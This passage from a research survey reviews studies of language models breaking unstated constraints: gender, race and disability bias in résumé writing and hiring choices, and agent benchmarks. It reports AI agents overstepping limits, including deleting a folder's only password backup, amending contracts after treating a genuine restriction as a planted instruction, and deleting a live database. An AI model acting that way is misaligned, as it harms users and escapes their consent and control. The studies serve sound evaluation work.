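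The people who would notice a harm may also have no way to report it. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, gives the example of predictive policing systems trained on biased arrest records, where the communities most affected are the least able to correct the model. LaCroix argues that one should always ask for whom a system is aligned, and that institutions must give affected communities a way to contest how it works. This requires more of a developer than collecting ratings, because a company usually chooses its own raters.

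Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest a way to include some of these reactions without asking for them. A system that tags photographs for a social network could be rewarded partly for the network's size, advertising revenue and publicity. They think Google probably suffered on all of these measures when its software tagged Black people as gorillas. In that case, users could see the tags, and the insult offended values that most people share. But when a hiring model rejects a good applicant, she sees only her own rejection, and the employer learns nothing about the mistake unless it hires some of the people the model turned down.

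## Do current language models respect constraints that nobody wrote down?

Someone who asks a language model to screen applicants or tidy a mailbox usually leaves most requirements unstated. Preference training is supposed to teach the model many of them. Researchers can test this by giving the model a task with one requirement left out and counting how often it violates that requirement. In 2025 and 2026 they tested two: that an applicant's sex or race should not affect a judgement, and that an agent should change only what the user asked it to change. Models often violated both. Writing the requirement down usually helped agents stay within their task, but in a large study of résumés it left much of the bias in place.

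### Résumés that models write and score

An applicant may use a language model to write a résumé, and the employer may use another to score it. A study published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026 simulated both steps. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), the researchers had six language models write 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations. They chose each applicant's gender at random, so any systematic difference between men's and women's résumés must come from the models.

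The average gap between men's and women's screening scores across all the résumés was close to zero, but women were at a disadvantage in some male-dominated occupations and at an advantage in some female-dominated ones. The models' suggested pay also varied by occupation. An auditor who looked only at the overall average would miss the gaps within occupations, as with the pooled recommendation rates for pymetrics.

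The models also put gender into the text they wrote. After the researchers removed direct references to gender, a classifier could still identify the intended gender with 81 per cent accuracy, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing.

Another study, published in *Nature* in October 2025, found a related bias about age (Stanford, 2025). ChatGPT generated nearly 40,000 résumés, filling in details that the request left open. According to Walsh's account for the University of California, it made women 1.6 years younger than men and gave them less work experience. It also rated older men as more qualified. An employer who constrained only the scoring would miss the gap in experience that ChatGPT had already introduced when writing the résumés.

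### Choosing between two people

In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, Rozado (2026) asked 20 language models to choose between a man and a woman. In 12 scenarios the person chosen would receive a benefit, such as a promotion, a mortgage or a university place, and in 12 others a harm, such as a layoff or an eviction. Each person came with a document, such as a manager's evaluation. Each model received every pair of documents twice, the second time with the genders swapped, so neither gender had better documents overall.

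| Outcome for the person chosen | How the model could tell gender | Share of choices that went to women |
|---|---|---|
| Good | A gender field and a name | 56.4% |
| Good | A name only | 54.1% |
| Bad | A gender field and a name | 48.7% |

A model that ignored gender and order would pick the same document both times, so women would get half of the choices. Women got 56.4 per cent, which means the share of pairs in which the woman won both times was 12.8 percentage points higher than the share in which the man did. Women had an advantage in 10 of the 12 scenarios with good outcomes, all except the two medical ones, about organ transplants and emergency treatment. Among the scenarios with bad outcomes, the only statistically significant difference was in a relationship dispute, where models blamed the man more often.

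Ethnicity had much less effect. Most models showed no significant difference between Black, White, Asian and Hispanic candidates in the good scenarios. Pooling all the models' choices revealed a very small difference, which disappeared when Rozado removed the ethnicity field.

The Manhattan Institute (2026), the American think tank that published the report in January, called the effects modest. That seems right for gender and ethnicity, but candidate order had a marked effect. In the good scenarios, most models tended to prefer the candidate who came first in the prompt. List position isn't a protected attribute, so an employer who wrote constraints for sex and race would have no reason to test for it. One simple check is to repeat the question with the order reversed and see whether the answer changes.

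Removing the gender field cut the women's lead from 12.8 to 8.2 percentage points, and Rozado thinks the rest remained because the names still revealed gender. An earlier experiment supports this explanation. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, first released as a preprint in May 2025, Rozado had 22 models make 30,800 choices between pairs of CVs for 70 professions. The models chose the woman 56.9 per cent of the time. When Rozado replaced the names with neutral labels, the models chose men and women equally often.

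Hiding gender worked so well there partly because each CV appeared under both a man's and a woman's name, so nothing else in it could reveal the gender. Real résumés may contain other clues, as the classifier's 81 per cent accuracy suggests, and removing the name would leave those in place.

When the models rated CVs one at a time instead of comparing two, women scored only negligibly higher. An employer could therefore get a different amount of bias from the same model and CVs by changing the form of the question.

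### Which groups gain and lose

The models Rozado tested favoured women, but not all models do. The Register (2025) reported on an audit of open-source models in which the female callback rate ranged from 1.4 per cent for Ministral to 87.3 per cent for Gemma. Llama-3.1 was the most balanced at 41 per cent. With a range that wide, an employer can't infer how one model will behave from tests of another, and needs to test any replacement.

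Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, tested 29 models in May 2026 on 177 occupations that cover nearly half of American employment. The models favoured female and Black candidates and penalised disabled ones. The effects were about as large as those of an extra six months to a year of education.

Wang and colleagues also compared models before and after post-training, the stage that includes preference training. Models that had only learned to predict text showed small demographic effects, and post-training made those effects larger. This gives some reason to doubt that a system will pick up unstated requirements from people, since post-training should have taught the models to disregard group membership in hiring. The audit that The Register covered attributed part of the bias to this stage, in which learning from human feedback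 makes models too agreeable, and the rest to gender patterns in the training data.

Some people would defend an advantage for groups that employers have long discriminated against. Rozado's report describes the disagreement over such advantages as one between treating individuals alike and making outcomes more equal across groups. But a penalty for disabled candidates does neither, and an employer who audited only for sex and race bias would not find it.

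### Asking the model to be fair

An employer who left fairness out of the instructions can add it in a sentence, but the bias may remain. When researchers in the November 2026 study asked for gender neutrality, much of the bias persisted, according to Bot Mutiny. More specific details about education and experience reduced some of the differences in the résumés that models wrote, but some differences in scoring remained. Similarly, in the hiring game with invented groups, telling the model to be fair helped only sometimes.

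One likely reason is that a model scoring only a woman's résumé can't compare her score with a man's, just as the rater who saw only the woman's salary advice had no man's advice to compare it with. Specific information might help because it leaves less for the model to fill in from learned associations about men and women.

The study may describe older models than its publication date suggests. *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination (2024)*, a registration Bocconi University filed in May 2024, seems to describe the same project. If so, the researchers designed the study more than two years before it appeared. Wang and colleagues' results are more recent, but they concern how much demographics affect a model, not whether an instruction can prevent that effect.

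### Extra changes in office work

Researchers can define the limit on side effects more precisely by listing every change the user has authorised. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (October 2026) did this for 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Eleven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen 3.5 Plus, tried each task once. A program then compared the changes they made with the authorised list.

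In one task, a user asks the agent to answer a client's urgent complaint. The agent should send a reply and do nothing else. Four of the 11 models also added a comment to a support ticket about the same problem. A test that checked only for the reply would have given them full marks.

Over all 2,211 runs, 15.2 per cent included an unauthorised change. The rate depended heavily on the kind of task.

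| What made the task risky | Example of an unauthorised change | Runs with such a change |
|---|---|---|
| An ambiguous request | Forwarding one of two emails that fit the description, without asking which | 38.8% |
| A related item nearby | Replying to a customer and also commenting on an internal ticket | 11.0% |
| A similar-looking item | Answering an email from the wrong sender | 7.8% |
| Possible knock-on effects | Moving a meeting and sending new invitations to outside partners | 6.5% |

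The benchmark's headline finding is that 12.8 per cent of runs that met the user's goal included an unauthorised change. However, the scoring counted every run on the 45 ambiguous tasks as a success, although those tasks had no goal to meet because the right response was to ask a question. Those tasks account for 192 of the 252 successful runs with an unauthorised change. On the other 156 tasks, 60 of 1,477 successful runs (4.1 per cent) included one.

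Models that met the goal more often did not necessarily make fewer unauthorised changes. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 met the goal at similar rates (88.1 and 87.6 per cent), but GPT-5.4 made unauthorised changes in 7.5 per cent of runs and DeepSeek in 23.9 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate of unauthorised changes, at 5.5 per cent, and Qwen 3.5 Plus had the highest, at 25.9 per cent.

People don't fully agree on what a user has implicitly allowed. Three volunteers judged 106 possible changes without seeing the benchmark's answers, and they reached no clear majority on 28. Of the other 78, the majority agreed with the benchmark on 72 and was more permissive on the remaining six. Counting only changes that people outside the workspace could see halves the overall rate to 7.6 per cent.

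### Files that the user did not mention

Coding agents, which run commands and edit files on a developer's computer, can do more lasting damage. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files and an old backup with the only copy of the passwords for a live database. The agent Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted everything, which also completed the task because the junk was gone.

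In May 2026 Qu and colleagues tested what happens when the user states the limits. They wrote 76 scenarios in two versions, identical except that one included a passage stating what the user consented to. They ran both versions in Claude Code with three models.

| Model | Runs that overstepped, limits stated | Runs that overstepped, limits left out |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
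| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

When the limits were stated, the agents almost always kept to them. Qu and colleagues conclude that a benchmark that states the limits tests whether an agent can follow written limits, although the aim is to test whether it can infer unwritten ones.

The size of this effect is uncertain. The researchers picked the 76 scenarios by hand and describe the result as an upper bound for especially sensitive cases. In a larger set of 500 scenarios, which also varied details such as the wording and the number of files, leaving out the limits raised the rate for Claude Code with GLM-4.6 by only 2.6 percentage points, which could be chance. When they repeated the 76 scenarios with MiniMax and different random settings, the rate without limits was 6.6 per cent instead of 21.1.

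The software around the model made a larger difference. On the 500 scenarios, Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7 per cent of runs in Claude Code, 10.4 per cent in Gemini CLI, 5.4 per cent in Codex CLI and 1.1 per cent in OpenHands, which asks the user before it continues. OpenHands completed slightly more tasks than the others, though its figures leave out runs that timed out. A person rechecked 50 runs and disagreed with about a quarter of the violations that automatic scoring found, all of one type, so the rates are probably somewhat too high.

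### Vague instructions

A user can also leave out part of the task itself. Ji, Zhang and colleagues studied this in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (July 2026), using 69 routine software operations tasks, such as deleting old branches of code or restarting a service. They wrote each instruction in 32 versions, which gave 2,208 prompts. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified its target, and whether a mistake would affect a contained test system or a shared one. They ran the prompts on five combinations of agent and model, using Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4.

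The agents acted on the wrong thing or went further than necessary in 27.0 to 46.3 per cent of all runs, depending on the combination. Ji and colleagues emphasise a higher range, 55.8 to 67.8 per cent, which counts only the runs in which the agent acted.

The precision with which the instruction identified the target made the most difference. When the target was exact, 67.9 per cent of the runs in which an agent acted were fully correct, compared with 8.6 per cent for the vaguest descriptions, such as "the old one" where several things were old. Vagueness about the action mattered less, lowering the rate from 50.9 to 29.4 per cent. Even an exact target did not make the agents safe, since 31.4 per cent of those runs still went beyond the necessary scope.

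The third variation is the closest test of an unwritten constraint. A careful employee is more cautious with a system that customers depend on than with a test copy, without being told. The agents made little distinction between the two, acting in 65.5 per cent of runs on contained systems and 64.0 per cent on shared ones, and the share of correct actions was almost the same.

Haiku stopped to ask a question in 38.3 per cent of runs in one agent and 44.5 per cent in another, while DeepSeek did so in 1.7 per cent. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in its own company's agent as in OpenCode, an independent agent. Ji and colleagues suspect that a built-in way to ask the user explains the difference. The agents asked more often when the target was unclear, but not when a mistake would do more damage.

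### What a written rule adds

Two of these studies tested models with and without an explicit rule, as did *CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026). In April 2026, it tested six models on 44 tasks in imitations of Gmail, Slack and three other office services. Twenty-four of the tasks tempted the agent to do something harmful, such as sending confidential files to an outsider. In some runs, the agent received ten written rules, five of them about safety. The table compares violations with and without a rule. Each study counted violations differently, so the figures can be compared only within a row.

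| Study | Rule | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues, 76 scenarios, three models | A statement of what the user consents to | 15.8–21.1% | 0.0–3.9% |
| *Task Success Is Not Enough*, 115 tasks, three models | Ask before contacting outsiders or changing anything the user did not name | 18.3–25.2% | 5.2–12.2% |
| Li and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in Gemini CLI | Ten general rules | 48% | 33% |
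| Li and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in OpenClaw | Ten general rules | 18% | 23% |

The rise in the last row may be chance, because each condition had only about 120 runs. Still, the narrow rules clearly worked better than the general ones. An agent about to send an email can check whether the recipient is an outsider, which is much easier than checking whether a résumé's score is fair. Every model in the office benchmark already had a general instruction to ask when a request was ambiguous, and the models ignored it in 38.8 per cent of the cases it was meant for.

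The rule about asking first reduced the number of tasks in which GPT-5.4 committed a violation from 21 to 6 out of 115, but it also reduced the number that met their goal from 110 to 91. The 45 ambiguous tasks counted as successes automatically, so the whole loss fell on the other 70. GPT-5.4 completed 65 of those (93 per cent) without the rule and 46 (66 per cent) with it. The loss would be smaller in real use, because a user could answer the question and the agent could then finish, whereas the benchmark stopped when the agent asked.

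A milder rule, which required the agent to list its intended changes before making them, reduced goal completion less. GPT-5.4 still met 91.3 per cent of goals, but its violation rate fell only from 18.3 to 13.0 per cent, which could be due to chance. Of the three models, only Qwen 3.5 Plus showed a clear reduction in violations.

A written rule can also cause a violation. In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, a legal document prohibited amending certain contracts until the client had been notified. One of the ten rules required agents to reject instructions planted in documents, a common way of hijacking them, but didn't specify how to tell planted instructions from genuine ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6, running in Claude Code, noticed the restriction, treated it as a planted instruction and changed all five contracts.

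Other failures broke constraints that Li and colleagues were unlikely to list. For example, when asked to clean up a mailbox once, Claude Opus 4.6 set up more than 23 permanent filters. Li and colleagues had also written their rules after studying failures on nearly the same tasks, so the rules would probably work less well on new tasks.

### From simulations to deployment

Experiments with invented candidates are good evidence of cause, because if only the name changes, the name explains the difference in the answers. These experiments are much weaker evidence of how many people lose jobs. Employers write their own prompts, use their own cut-off scores and often have a person make the final choice, and real men and women don't send in identical résumés. The Stanford study of four million applications measured real recommendations but could not show why groups received different ones.

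Office sandboxes have similar limits. Their designers put a trap in most tasks, so 15.2 per cent is not the rate to expect in everyday email. Ji and colleagues also let agents act without approval, whereas many products ask the user first. Asking may protect users less than it seems to, since Claude Code's users approve 93 per cent of its requests, according to an Anthropic report that Ji and colleagues cite.

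Agents may also behave differently because the setting is artificial. In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 refused 39 runs in one agent after it saw a warning that authentication was switched off, a feature of the imitation services. Those refusals helped give it the lowest rate of unsafe actions, 7 per cent, but they don't show that it was more careful.

Most of these agents ran on models from early 2026 or before. A newer model, GPT-6 Luna, still often harmed absent teams in Choudhury and colleagues' tests, but the tasks in those tests were too different for a direct comparison.

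These failures also occur outside the laboratory. In 2026, a coding agent at the company PocketOS was reportedly working on a test system when it deleted the live database and its backups, disrupting the car-rental firms that relied on them. Ji and colleagues point out that the instruction had not confined the agent to the test system. But such reports can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody counts the tasks in which an agent could have done the same damage but didn't.
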